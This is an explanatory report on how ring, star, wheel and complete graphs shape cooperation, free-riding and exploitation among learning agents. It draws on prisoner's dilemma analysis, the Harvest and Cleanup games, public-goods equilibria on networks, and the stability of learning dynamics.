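# How network shape affects cooperation and exploitation among learning agents: ring, star, wheel and complete graphs

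## What do the four graphs look like, and what can a link between learning agents mean?

A learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error how to act, using a numerical reward. When several agents share a task, the pattern of links between them (their graph) affects whether they cooperate, which of them gains the most and which bears the losses. This report compares the ring, the star, the wheel and the complete graph. All agents occupy equivalent positions in the ring and the complete graph, while the star and the wheel each have a hub, one agent linked to all the others.

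How well a hub does depends on what a link means as well as on the shape of the graph. Gao and Ventresca (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, trained five agents on a star. The hub ended up with the least reward when every agent's training reward included its neighbours' rewards, and with the most when agents counted only those neighbours who lay on the way to the most central agent. Bakker, Everett and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling Cooperation in Network Games with Spatio-Temporal Complexity*, built a simulated supply chain in which no agent's reward included anyone else's, and the agent on whom all the others depended earned the most.

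### The four graphs

With five agents, A to E, a ring (also called a cycle) has the links A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E and E–A, so each agent has two neighbours. In a star, the only links are between the hub, A, and each of the other four agents, called leaves. A wheel keeps these four links and adds the loop B–C–D–E–B, so each outer agent, or rim agent, has three neighbours. In a complete graph, every pair of agents is linked, which makes ten links. *Different types of networks*, a textbook chapter on simulating games on graphs, uses the same definitions and treats the complete graph as the unstructured case because it doesn't limit which agents can be neighbours. The number of agents, N, includes the hub.

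The smallest wheel has four agents, a triangle plus a hub, and is identical to the complete graph. With five agents, the wheel lacks only two of the complete graph's links (B–D and C–E), so a five-agent experiment is a weak test of any difference between them. With 32 agents, the wheel has 62 links and the complete graph has 496.

The table uses three properties. An agent's degree is its number of neighbours. The average path length is the number of links on the shortest route between two agents, averaged over all pairs. A graph is symmetric if any agent could take any other's place and leave the pattern of links unchanged. The table includes sizes 5 and 32 because Gao and Ventresca trained groups of five on all four graphs, while Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, used groups of 32, though mostly on randomly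 generated graphs.

| Graph | All positions alike? | Degree, N = 5 | Average path length, N = 5 | Degree, N = 32 | Average path length, N = 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ring | Yes | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 8.26 |
| Star | No | hub 4, leaf 1 | 1.6 | hub 31, leaf 1 | 1.94 |
| Wheel | No | hub 4, rim agent 3 | 1.2 | hub 31, rim agent 3 | 1.88 |
| Complete | Yes | 4 | 1 | 31 | 1 |

With five agents, the average path is slightly shorter in a ring than in a star. With 32 agents, it is more than four times as long in the ring as in the star. A hub keeps all agents within two links of each other however large the group grows, but the average path in a ring gets longer as agents are added, so a result from a small ring may not hold for a large one.

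Average degree can also fail to reveal a hub. It is 1.98 in a star of 100 agents and 2 in a ring of 100, but the star's hub has 99 neighbours and each of its other agents has only one.

The experiments also refer to betweenness and cliques. An agent's betweenness measures how often it lies on the shortest routes between other agents. A clique is a group of agents who are all linked to one another, and the smallest one beyond a linked pair is a triangle. The five-agent ring and the star contain no triangles, while in a wheel the hub forms one with every pair of adjacent rim agents.

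The star is the extreme case of a graph with a centre. According to *A Graph-theoretic perspective on centrality*, Freeman observed in 1979 that degree, betweenness and closeness (how short an agent's routes to everyone else are) all reach their maximum at the middle of a star. A wheel's hub has the same degree but carries a smaller share of the shortest routes between other agents. In the five-agent wheel, B and D can reach each other in two steps through A, C or E, so the hub carries only a third of the shortest routes between opposite rim agents. With 32 agents, it carries about 96% of the shortest routes between rim agents without a direct link, which makes it much more like a star's hub.

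### Playing, caring and depending

A playing link joins two agents that play a game with each other. Son and colleagues use links this way. Each of their 32 agents repeatedly meets a randomly chosen neighbour, and the two play one round of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each chooses whether to cooperate. Two agents with no link between them never play each other, and affect each other only through what the agents between them learn.

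A caring link is a link through which an agent's training reward includes its neighbour's reward. In the simplest version that Gao and Ventresca tested, an agent's training reward is its own game reward plus the sum of its neighbours' game rewards:

training reward of i = rᵢ + α Σ rⱼ, summed over the neighbours j of i, with α = 1.

On a five-agent star, the hub's training reward is therefore the total for the whole group, while a leaf's reward covers only the leaf and the hub. Treating a relationship as a reward term is an older idea, which Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) credit to Haeri in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*. Haeri's graphs can weight each relationship differently.

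The graph of caring links affects only the reward formula. All five agents move about in the same small world, compete for the same apples and can get in each other's way, whether or not they are linked. When Gao and Ventresca report that the hub earned the least, they mean game reward (apples and fines), not training reward. An agent can collect few apples and still get a very high training reward, which is what its training maximises.

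A dependence link means that one agent needs another's action to earn a reward. In the supply chain of Bakker and colleagues, four agents each own a processing centre. Goods arrive at a source and travel from centre to centre, waiting at each until its owner stands on the right tile and processes them, which earns the owner a reward of 1. A centre has a 25% chance of breaking down after each item. In most of the experiments, a repair requires two agents to stand on two tiles at once, so the owner needs a helper, who loses time it could spend processing goods.

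The links of a plain graph do not show which agent depends on which. The last agent in the chain earns nothing unless every centre before it works. The first agent depends on no earlier centre, but it needs a second agent at its own centre when something breaks. Bakker and colleagues tested chains and branching chains of four agents, not stars, so their result applies to a star's hub only by analogy.

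Links can also only carry information or neural-network parameters between learners. In the algorithms that Bolliger, Zauter and Ziegler developed in *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025), neighbours share parts of their neural networks during training, but the links play no role when the agents act. *How to Organize your Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018) compares the efficiency of such arrangements and reports that 1,000 learners in a carefully chosen communication graph could perform about as well as 3,000 in a complete one. This result concerns how well a group learns and doesn't show which agents exploit others.

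### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets R (the reward). If both defect, each gets P (the punishment). If only one defects, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S.

The first condition means that a player scores higher by defecting whatever the other player does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. This game is the simplest example of a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does so. The second condition ensures that, when the game repeats, two players who take turns exploiting each other score lower than two who always cooperate.

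In Son and colleagues' game, cooperating lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 5, which gives T = 5, R = 4, P = 0 and S = −1. They then shift and rescale these payoffs to T = 0.3, R = 0.2, P = −0.2 and S = −0.3, so that neither move has an initial advantage in the untrained networks. In their basic set-up, an agent observes its opponent's last move but not the opponent's identity, so it can respond to a defector but cannot keep retaliating against a particular one.

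### How the agents learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. Training changes the policy to increase the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, discounted by how far away they are. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, the value used in all the social dilemma experiments above, a reward 100 steps away still counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Cooperation often lowers an agent's reward now and raises it only later, if at all, so an agent with a low discount factor would have little reason to learn it.

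One way to learn is to estimate Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the return an agent can expect if it takes that action and acts as well as possible from then on. After each step, the agent compares its estimate with the reward it got plus γ times its highest estimate for the next state, and adjusts the first estimate to narrow the gap. Son and colleagues' agents learn this way, using a small neural network to produce the estimates.

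An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate might never discover that another was better, so agents also have to explore. The exploration rate describes how much an agent's choices depart from the action it currently rates best. Son and colleagues set it at 0.05, so the agent picks at random in one decision out of twenty. With two actions available, half of those random picks are the action it already rates best, so it departs from that action in about one decision out of forty.

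The agents in Harvest, Cleanup and the supply chain use a different method, actor-critic. One part of each agent's neural network (the actor) gives a probability for each action, and another (the critic) predicts future reward. Training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic predicted. The agents explore because they choose actions at random according to the actor's probabilities.

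All of these methods work best in a stable environment, but when several agents learn at once, each agent's environment changes as the others learn. With the payoffs above, if a neighbour cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 0.5q − 0.3 on average in a single round and defecting earns 0.5q − 0.2. The agent's own choice therefore changes its average reward by 0.1, while a neighbour's switch from always defecting to always cooperating changes it by 0.5, whichever move the agent picks. Most of the variation in an agent's reward can therefore come from what its neighbours are learning rather than from its own actions, and estimates from earlier in training become outdated. For this reason, Son and colleagues' agents discard their stored experience after every update. Son and colleagues also point out that the usual theoretical guarantee that a learner will improve does not hold in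 this setting.

### Harvest and Cleanup

Cooperating is a single choice in the prisoner's dilemma, but it takes a long series of moves in Harvest and Cleanup, two games played on a two-dimensional grid. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses both games to study groups of five agents. Each agent sees only the area around itself, and each apple is worth 1. A round (an episode) of Harvest lasts 1,000 steps.

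In Harvest, the chance that an empty spot regrows its apple on a given step depends on how many apples remain within two squares. It is 5% with three or more, 2% with two and 0.5% with one. With none, the spot stays bare until the episode ends. An apple in a dense patch returns after about 20 steps on average, and one with a single remaining neighbour after about 200. Cooperation here means leaving apples unpicked. The agent that holds back bears the whole loss, and any agent can pick the apples it left.

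In Cleanup, cooperating means doing work rather than showing restraint. Apples grow in an orchard, but they grow more slowly as waste builds up in a separate river, and above a certain level of waste they stop growing. The game starts just above that level, so no apples grow until an agent removes some waste with its cleaning beam. Agents earn nothing for cleaning. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) explain in *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* that the beam reaches only a short distance, so an agent has to leave the orchard to use it. The other agents can stay and pick apples while it cleans.

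In both games, every agent also has a fining beam. A hit reduces the user's reward by 1 and the target's by 50, while a miss changes neither. No agent receives the 50, so the group loses it. The beam can deter over-picking, but a selfish agent can also use it to hurt a rival at little loss to itself, so counting shots is not enough to distinguish policing from aggression.

Hughes and colleagues tested whether Harvest and Cleanup are really social dilemmas, which is not obvious for games this complicated. In Harvest, they forced some agents to cooperate by barring them from sparse patches. In Cleanup, they forced some to free-ride by taking away the cleaning beam, and gave the rest a small share in the group's reward so that they would clean. Then they compared the rewards of cooperators and defectors for different numbers of each. They found that both games are social dilemmas. Everyone did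 better under full cooperation than under full defection, but in some mixes of cooperators and defectors, defecting brought more reward.

### How to measure exploitation

Exploitation means that one agent gains from another's costly cooperation without cooperating in return. No single number fully measures this, and the experiments use several partial measures.

The simplest is unequal reward. Hughes and colleagues compute an equality score from the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

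E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ),

where Rᵢ is agent i's reward over an episode. It equals 1 when all earn the same. If one agent out of five takes everything, it falls to 0.2. But if four agents share everything equally and the fifth gets nothing, the score is still 0.8, which sounds fairly equal and describes a badly exploited hub rather well. For a star or a wheel one needs the rewards position by position. Fines complicate matters further, since an agent can have a low reward because it picked few apples or because somebody kept shooting it.

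Gao and Ventresca's bridging capacity index takes position into account. Each agent gets a score for how far it connects others who lack links among themselves, and the index is the average of these scores, weighted by reward. On a five-agent star, the hub scores 0.75 and the leaves 0, so the index is 0.75 times the hub's share of the reward. On the ring and the complete graph, all agents have the same score, so the index stays the same however unequal the rewards become. On the five-agent wheel, a higher index means that the hub has a smaller share of the reward, because the formula gives 0.344 to each rim agent and 0.306 to the hub, whose neighbours have so many links to one another.

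Unequal unpaid work comes closer to the definition. In Cleanup, Gao and Ventresca divide an agent's cleaning actions by the sum of its cleaning actions and apples collected, so an agent that only cleans scores 1 and one that only picks apples scores 0. The ratio describes an agent's role and not how hard it works, since an agent that collects no apples scores 1 whether it cleans ten times or five hundred. It can show an unequal division of work even in a group that is doing well. Hughes and colleagues found successful groups of five in which two agents did most of the cleaning.

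For the supply chain, Bakker and colleagues record who repairs whose centre and use this to compute a reciprocity score. The score ranges from 0, when all help goes one way, to 1, when the agents in each pair help each other equally.

In the prisoner's dilemma, one can directly count the share of encounters in which one agent cooperates and the other defects. This share also needs a baseline, because two agents that decide by coin toss produce such an encounter half the time without having learned anything. Two agents that have learned to cooperate, but still explore at Son and colleagues' rate, produce one by accident about 5% of the time. The share also has to be broken down by agent, because it can be the same whether two agents take turns exploiting each other or one always exploits the other.

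All of these measures can look good when agents don't cooperate, so low exploitation is a good result only if the total reward is also decent. If everyone defects, no encounter is one-sided and all agents earn the same. Gao and Ventresca's five agents without caring links came close to this in Cleanup, earning nearly identical rewards, about 3 each on average.

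## What can be deduced from the four shapes alone?

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the shape of the graph makes no difference to what an agent should do. Suppose an agent has k neighbours, m of them cooperate, and it must make the same move against all k. It earns mR + (k − m)S if it cooperates and mT + (k − m)P if it defects. The gain from defecting is

m(T − R) + (k − m)(P − S),

which is positive for every k and m, because T > R and P > S. With the commonly used payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the gain is simply k + m. A hub can gain more than a leaf, but both should defect. A known number of rounds doesn't help, since the last round is then a single round, which leaves no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the start. The shape can matter only if the game has no known end, if the agents learn rather than calculate, or if they play a different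 game.

### How many defectors can an agent tolerate?

If the agents play indefinitely with these payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, a steady reward of v per round is worth 10v in total, 9v of it from after the first round. Each agent still makes one move per round against all its neighbours. We assume that once a cooperating agent defects, its neighbours defect in every later round.

An agent with four neighbours can earn more by cooperating than by defecting, even if one neighbour exploits it by always defecting. If the agent keeps cooperating, it earns 3 from each of the other three neighbours, or 9 per round, for a total of 90. If it defects, it earns 16 in the first round (5 from each cooperator and 1 from the defector) and 4 in every later round, for a total of 52. Cooperating also earns more with two permanent defectors (60 against 48), but not with three (30 against 44).

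| Position, N = 5 | Neighbours | Permanent defectors tolerated | Cooperate or defect at that number | Cooperate or defect with one more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaf of a star | 1 | 0 | 30 or 14 | 0 or 10 |
| Ring agent | 2 | 1 | 30 or 24 | 0 or 20 |
| Rim agent of a wheel | 3 | 1 | 60 or 38 | 30 or 34 |
| Hub, or any agent in a complete graph | 4 | 2 | 60 or 48 | 30 or 44 |

In general, cooperating is at least as good as defecting if the share of cooperating neighbours is large enough:

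m/k ≥ (P − S) / (R − S − (1 − γ)(T − P)),

provided the denominator is positive. Here the threshold is 1/2.6, or about 38%. In a star or complete graph of 32 agents, an agent with 31 neighbours therefore needs 12 cooperators and can tolerate 19 defectors. A leaf has only one neighbour, so its share is either 0 or 1, and since the threshold is above 0, a leaf should never put up with a hub that always defects, whatever the payoffs. Only an agent with several neighbours can go on being a victim of some of them, because the others make its cooperation worthwhile.

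Such a victim can still earn the highest total reward. Suppose two leaves of a five-agent star always defect, while the hub and the other two leaves cooperate. The hub earns 6 per round, the defecting leaves 5 each and the cooperating leaves 3 each. The hub earns the most because it plays four games per round, although it averages only 1.5 per game. It therefore ranks first by total reward even though it is the only victim in a count of one-sided encounters.

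Equal positions don't prevent exploitation either. In a complete graph of five agents, two can always defect while the other three cooperate. Each cooperator faces two defectors, the most it tolerates. Cooperators earn 6 each per round, and defectors earn 16.

The threat to defect for good is the weak point of the example, because an agent doesn't always gain by carrying it out. If a leaf starts to defect and the hub expects it to continue, the hub should still cooperate, because with three cooperating neighbours it earns 90 by cooperating and 52 by defecting. Its threat against a single leaf is therefore not credible. A leaf's threat against the hub is credible, since a leaf with a defecting hub earns 10 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. On a ring, an agent with one newly defecting neighbour should also keep cooperating as long as its other neighbour does, since it earns 30 that way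 and 24 by defecting. In a complete graph everyone sees every move, so all the others can start defecting as soon as one agent does, and if each expects the rest to do so, each does best to join in.

The rule that each agent makes the same move against all its neighbours matters just as much. If an agent could choose a separate move for each neighbour, every link would be its own two-player game, no agent would keep cooperating with a permanent defector, and the network's shape would again make no difference. Son and colleagues' agents are between these two cases, since they can respond to an opponent's last move but not to its identity.

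### When one contributor nearby is enough

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the hub has reason to keep cooperating because its other neighbours cooperate. In some other tasks, a neighbour's effort removes an agent's reason to make any of its own. Bramoullé and Kranton (2007) studied such a game in *Public goods in networks*, with innovation as their main example. One agent does the work of trying something new, and its neighbours can copy the result without doing that work themselves.

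Each agent i chooses an effort xᵢ of zero or more and earns

b(xᵢ + Σ xⱼ) − c xᵢ, summed over the neighbours j of i.

An agent's benefit b rises with the total effort that it and its neighbours contribute, but with diminishing returns, while each unit of its own effort costs c. If effort is measured in units of what an agent would contribute alone, its best response is to make up any shortfall between its neighbours' total and 1, which is max(1 − Σ xⱼ, 0). An agent whose neighbours contribute nothing gains by contributing, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma, and the agents' conflict is over who contributes.

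A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. Bramoullé and Kranton looked in particular at equilibria in which every agent contributes either 1 or nothing. In these equilibria, no two contributors can be neighbours, because each would then cut back. Every free-rider must have at least one contributor next to it, because otherwise it would start to contribute. Graph theorists call a set of contributors that meets both conditions a maximal independent set. *Optimal equilibria of the best shot game* (2010) studies a yes-or-no version of the game with the same equilibria, in which an agent contributes only if none of its neighbours does.

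With five agents, one can list all of them:

| Graph | Who contributes | Fewest contributors next to any free-rider | Stable under the 2007 condition? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ring | any two non-adjacent agents | 1 | No |
| Star | the hub | 1 | No |
| Star | all four leaves | 4 | Yes |
| Wheel | the hub | 1 | No |
| Wheel | two opposite rim agents | 2 | Yes |
| Complete | any one agent | 1 | No |

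The last column applies Bramoullé and Kranton's stability condition. An equilibrium is stable if, after a small change in anyone's effort, the agents' best responses lead back to it. This happens only in all-or-nothing equilibria in which every free-rider is linked to at least two contributors. In *Multiple Public Goods in Networks*, Kundu and Pandey (2021) prove the same condition for a version with several goods and explain why one contributor isn't enough.

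For example, suppose the hub of a star with four leaves contributes 1, and one leaf's effort rises from 0 to 0.01. If all agents respond at the same time, the hub cuts its effort to 0.99 and the leaf drops back to 0. All four leaves are now 0.01 short, so each contributes 0.01 while the hub returns to 1. The hub then responds to the leaves' total of 0.04 by cutting its effort to 0.96, which leaves each leaf 0.04 short. The disturbance quadruples every two rounds. When the four leaves contribute 1 each instead, the hub needs only 1 of their 4 units, so it still contributes nothing if one leaf's effort drops slightly.

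So the hub free-rides in the stable equilibria of both the star and the wheel. It has the same links as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma above, where it is the agent most exposed to exploitation, but here it is the best placed to free-ride.

The results for the hub hardly depend on there being five agents, but those for the ring depend on it quite a lot. On a ring with an even number of agents, every other agent can contribute, which puts two contributors next to each free-rider and makes the equilibrium stable. A ring of 32 has two such equilibria. In a wheel, the number of rim agents matters. The four rim agents of a five-agent wheel can alternate, but the 31 rim agents of a 32-agent wheel cannot, so none of the larger wheel's equilibria is stable. *Public Goods Provision in Directed Networks* (2025) extends the model to one-way links. If each agent on a one-way ring benefits only from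 the next agent, it should contribute exactly when that agent doesn't. Contributors and free-riders would have to alternate, which is impossible with five agents, so a one-way ring of five has no all-or-nothing equilibrium.

The 2007 condition also rejects some equilibria for a technical reason. In a complete graph, any division of one unit of effort among the agents is an equilibrium, so after a disturbance they may settle on a slightly different division. In *Stability in Games with Continua of Equilibria*, Bervoets and Faure (2018) therefore ask whether agents who move gradually towards their best responses return to the same connected family of equilibria, even if not to the same equilibrium. A family passes this test only if it contains at least one all-or-nothing equilibrium and, in every such equilibrium it contains, each contributor and the free-riders who rely on that contributor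 alone are all linked to one another.

Under this wider test, the complete graph and the five-agent ring both have a stable family. The hub still fails as sole contributor, because the leaves of a star are not linked to one another and neither are opposite rim agents of a wheel. The complete graph's stable family includes the equal division, with each of the five agents contributing 0.2. On the ring, equal shares of 1/3 are an equilibrium but not a stable one. In the ring's stable family, one agent contributes 1, its two neighbours contribute nothing and the other two agents divide one unit between them.

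### If a neighbour's effort is an imperfect substitute

Suppose a neighbour's effort is worth only a fraction δ < 1 of an agent's own, instead of the same amount as assumed so far. *Games Played on Networks* (Bramoullé and Kranton, 2015) reports that if agent A is linked to agent B and to all of B's other neighbours, A never contributes more than B in any equilibrium. The hub therefore cannot be the sole contributor in the star or the wheel. Its effort would not be quite enough for the outer agents, so each would add some of its own, and the hub would then cut back.

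The same survey gives a threshold for when unequal equilibria can appear on the symmetric graphs, where all agents have the same number of neighbours. The threshold depends on the lowest eigenvalue of the matrix of links, which is negative and has a larger magnitude when the graph more strongly feeds a change in one agent's effort back to that agent. Equal contributions are the only equilibrium if δ is below 1 divided by this magnitude. With five agents, the eigenvalue is −1 in the complete graph, so the condition covers every δ below 1. On the ring it is about −1.62, so the condition guarantees this only for δ below about 0.62.

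At δ = 0.8, for example, five agents in a complete graph each contribute about 0.24. Five agents on a ring would each contribute about 0.38 if they shared the work equally, but a small disturbance pushes them away from this equal split. In the stable outcome, one agent contributes 1, its two neighbours contribute nothing, and the other two agents contribute about 0.56 each. The ring is as symmetric as the complete graph, but its agents are much more likely to divide into workers and free-riders.

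### Stability, welfare and the order of moves

Stable outcomes aren't necessarily good for the group. With perfect substitutes, the star's stable equilibrium, in which only the leaves contribute, takes three more units of effort than the unstable one, in which only the hub contributes. The only benefit is that the hub has 4 units within reach instead of 1. Each unit beyond the first is worth less than c to the hub, so the extra benefit is less than the extra cost of 3c, and the group would be better off with the unstable equilibrium. In the wheel, either equilibrium could be better for the group. Two opposite rim agents together contribute one unit more than the hub would alone, but three free-riders then have 2 units within reach instead of 1.

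Bramoullé and Kranton's 2007 paper describes a related trade-off, in which a new link gives agents access to more effort but weakens their incentive to contribute. Adding four rim links to a star to make a wheel reduces the total effort in the stable equilibria from 4 to 2. Adding the last two links to make the graph complete reduces it to 1.

The yes-or-no game allows a simpler check that doesn't rely on small disturbances. Start with no contributors and let the agents choose one at a time in random order. The first to choose always contributes. If the hub of a five-agent star goes first, it ends up as the only contributor, but this happens in only one order out of five. In the other four, a leaf goes first, the hub free-rides and every leaf ends up contributing. With 32 agents, the hub contributes only once in 32 times. (Agents who keep choosing in turn reach an equilibrium within two rounds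 from any start, as *Classifying Convergence Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games* (2021) shows.)

Each position therefore has a definite chance of doing the work:

| Graph, N = 5 | Chance that the hub contributes | Chance that any other agent contributes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ring | no hub | 40% |
| Star | 20% | 80% |
| Wheel | 20% | 40% |
| Complete | no hub | 20% |

All of this assumes that the first contributor nearby matters most. If the benefit grows steadily with every additional contributing neighbour, close-knit groups have the advantage. Polanski (2023) analyses that case for farsighted agents and finds that the decision to contribute depends on k-cores. A k-core is a group in which every member has at least k neighbours inside the group. With five agents, the ring is a 2-core, the wheel a 3-core and the complete graph a 4-core. A star has no 2-core, because each outer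 agent has only one neighbour. By this measure the star is the least cohesive of the four, although its hub is connected to every other agent.

### Equal positions, equal rewards on average

On the five-agent ring, two agents contribute and three don't, but each agent has the same 40% chance of contributing. This is one case of a general result that also holds for learning agents.

If the graph is symmetric, all the agents use the same learning rule, and swapping the agents' initial networks or random seeds gives an equally likely start, then all agents have the same expected reward. To prove this, consider any two agents, i and j. Because the graph is symmetric, we can relabel the agents so that i takes j's place and every link still joins the same places. This leaves the graph, the learning rules and the probability of each start unchanged, so every possible course of training is as likely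 as before. Since i is now in j's place, the rewards of i and j must have the same probability distribution, and therefore the same expected value.

The proof assumes nothing about how the agents learn or whether their behavior converges, but it does assume that everything outside the graph is symmetric across agents. A fixed order of moves would violate this assumption, as would a grid world in which one agent always starts next to the apples. On a ring or a complete graph, a difference between positions that persists over many runs therefore indicates an asymmetry of this kind rather than an effect of the shape.

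The same argument covers part of the star and the wheel. Swapping a star's leaves or rotating a wheel's rim doesn't change the links, so the leaves have equal expected rewards, and so do the rim agents. With five or more agents, the shape can produce a difference in expected reward only between the hub and the others. The proof can't show which of them gains, and the experiments with caring and dependence links give opposite answers.

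A graph's symmetry does not limit inequality within a single run. If one of five agents, chosen at random, took everything in each run, all five would have nearly the same average over many runs, but the equality score of every run would be 0.2. Averaging the rewards before computing the score would give nearly 1, so on symmetric graphs one has to measure inequality run by run.

### How identical learners can become unequal

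Even two identical learners can end up with unequal payoffs. In *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Fujimoto and Kaneko (2019) modelled two players who repeatedly play each other, so the graph is a single link. Each player has one probability of cooperating after the other player cooperated and another of cooperating after the other defected. Each gradually adjusts both probabilities in whichever direction raises its own long-run payoff, assuming the other's strategy stays fixed. Both players follow the same rule, which involves no chance, so any inequality has to come from their starting strategies.

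With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the players can end up in mutual cooperation, mutual defection, or one of a range of stable states in which one player exploits the other. In the most unequal of these, the exploiter cooperates in a quarter of the rounds and the victim in two thirds. The exploiter earns 13/4 per round, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation, and the victim earns 7/6, still more than the 1 from mutual defection.

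Working back from these figures gives the two strategies. The exploiter cooperates with probability 3/8 after the victim cooperates and never after the victim defects. The victim always cooperates after the exploiter cooperates, and cooperates with probability 5/9 after the exploiter defects. Neither has a reason to change. If the victim switched to permanent defection, the exploiter would stop cooperating and the victim's payoff would fall from 7/6 to 1. If the exploiter always defected, the victim would cooperate less often and the exploiter's payoff would fall from 3.25 to about 3.22.

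This qualifies the earlier result about leaves. A leaf, which has only one neighbour, should never tolerate a neighbour that always defects, but it can be better off accepting one that sometimes cooperates.

Small differences in starting strategy can determine which player is exploited. In one set of simulations, with R raised to 3.25, Fujimoto and Kaneko gave player 1 a strategy close to tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move. It cooperated with probability 0.9 after cooperation and 0.1 after defection. Player 2 also cooperated with probability 0.9 after cooperation, and they varied only its probability of cooperating after defection. At 0.1, the players were identical and reached full cooperation. At 0.25, player 2 became too forgiving and player 1 ended up exploiting it. At 0.65, player 2 began to punish player 1 in time, and they returned to full cooperation. At 0.7, the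 punishment went further and player 2 ended up exploiting player 1. If each player were equally likely to get either starting strategy, their expected rewards would be equal, as the symmetry argument requires, but at 0.25 or 0.7 every run would still end in exploitation.

Stable exploitation requires T − R > P − S, meaning that defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector. The player that mostly faces cooperation then has more reason to defect than the player that mostly faces defection. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the two gains are 2 and 1. When Fujimoto and Kaneko raised R to 4.5, the gain from defecting against a cooperator fell to 0.5, and only mutual cooperation and mutual defection remained stable.

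Son and colleagues' payoffs are exactly on the boundary because T − R equals P − S. In that case, Fujimoto and Kaneko's model has no stable exploitation. The model's learners are much simpler than neural networks and have only one partner each, so this result doesn't rule out lasting exploitation among Son and colleagues' agents. But an experiment with those payoffs is poorly suited to finding this mechanism on any of the four graphs.

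## Do learning agents settle down on every graph?

Fujimoto and Kaneko's two players always ended up in one stable state or another. A larger group of learners may never settle, because each agent keeps adjusting to neighbours who are still adjusting to it. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, proved that agents do settle if they explore enough, and that how much exploration this takes depends on the graph. Agents have settled when their probabilities of choosing each action stop changing, though they still pick their moves at random according to those probabilities.

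All links in this model are playing links. An agent uses the same policy against all its neighbours, and its reward is the sum of what it earns on each link.

### The learning rule

These agents are simpler than Son and colleagues' Q-learners. They observe no state and give no weight to future rewards, so the Q-value of an action is just a running average of what that action has been worth lately. At each step, agent k updates the Q-value of every action i:

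Qₖᵢ ← (1 − α) Qₖᵢ + α rₖᵢ

Here rₖᵢ is the average reward action i would bring against the neighbours' current policies. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old rewards fade. With α = 0.1, a reward from ten steps ago counts for about 35% as much as the latest one.

The agent then turns its Q-values into probabilities with the Boltzmann rule:

xₖᵢ = exp(Qₖᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Qₖⱼ/τ)

The exploration rate is τ (the papers write T, which already stands for the temptation payoff). It is an amount of reward, unlike Son and colleagues' exploration rate of 0.05, which is a probability. With two actions, an agent picks the one with the higher Q-value 73% of the time if the gap between them is τ, and 95% of the time if the gap is 3τ. As τ grows from tiny to huge, the agent goes from almost always picking the action it rates higher to choosing almost at random.

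For example, if the hub of a star cooperates half the time in Son and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, a leaf's average payoff is −0.05 for cooperating and 0.05 for defecting. If both of the leaf's Q-values start at 0 and α is 0.1, they are −0.005 and 0.005 after one step. With τ = 0.4, the leaf then defects 50.6% of the time.

If the steps are very small, the probabilities follow a smooth path:

ẋₖᵢ / xₖᵢ = rₖᵢ − r̄ₖ + τ Σⱼ xₖⱼ ln(xₖⱼ/xₖᵢ)

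The left side is the growth rate of the probability of action i, and r̄ₖ is the agent's average reward under its current policy. An action that earns more than average becomes more likely. The last term works against this by raising the probability of rarely used actions. With two actions, the equation becomes much simpler if one follows the logarithm of the odds, z = ln(x_D/x_C), as Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) do in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*:

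dz/dt = (r_D − r_C) − τz

The gain from defecting pushes the odds towards defection, and exploration pulls them back towards even.

The agents' probabilities stop changing when the two forces balance for every agent. The probabilities then follow the Boltzmann rule with the actual average rewards in place of the Q-values. This is a quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995. Each agent responds to the others' play by choosing better actions more often, but it never drops any action entirely. As τ shrinks towards 0, the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium.

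### How much exploration is enough?

Hussain and colleagues proved that the agents reach the same equilibrium from every starting point if at least one of three conditions holds for every agent k:

- C1: τₖ > δₖ dₖ
- C2: τₖ > ½ σ d_max
- C3: τₖ > ½ σ λ, provided that every link carries the same game

In C1, dₖ is the agent's degree and δₖ is the most that a single neighbour can change the reward for one of the agent's actions by switching to a different action itself. In Son and colleagues' game, δₖ is 0.5. Under C1, agents with few neighbours can explore less than the hub. In C2, d_max is the highest degree in the graph.

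σ measures how far the interests of two linked agents coincide. It is the norm of the matrix that holds the sum of the two agents' payoffs for each pair of moves. The norm is the most that a matrix can stretch a vector. In Son and colleagues' game, the two payoffs add up to 0.4 if both agents cooperate, −0.4 if both defect and 0 otherwise, so σ = 0.4. In a zero-sum game, one agent's gain is the other's loss, so σ is 0 and any positive exploration rate is enough, provided that all the agents explore. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) gives a seven-agent example in which exploration by only some of the agents did not guarantee a unique outcome.

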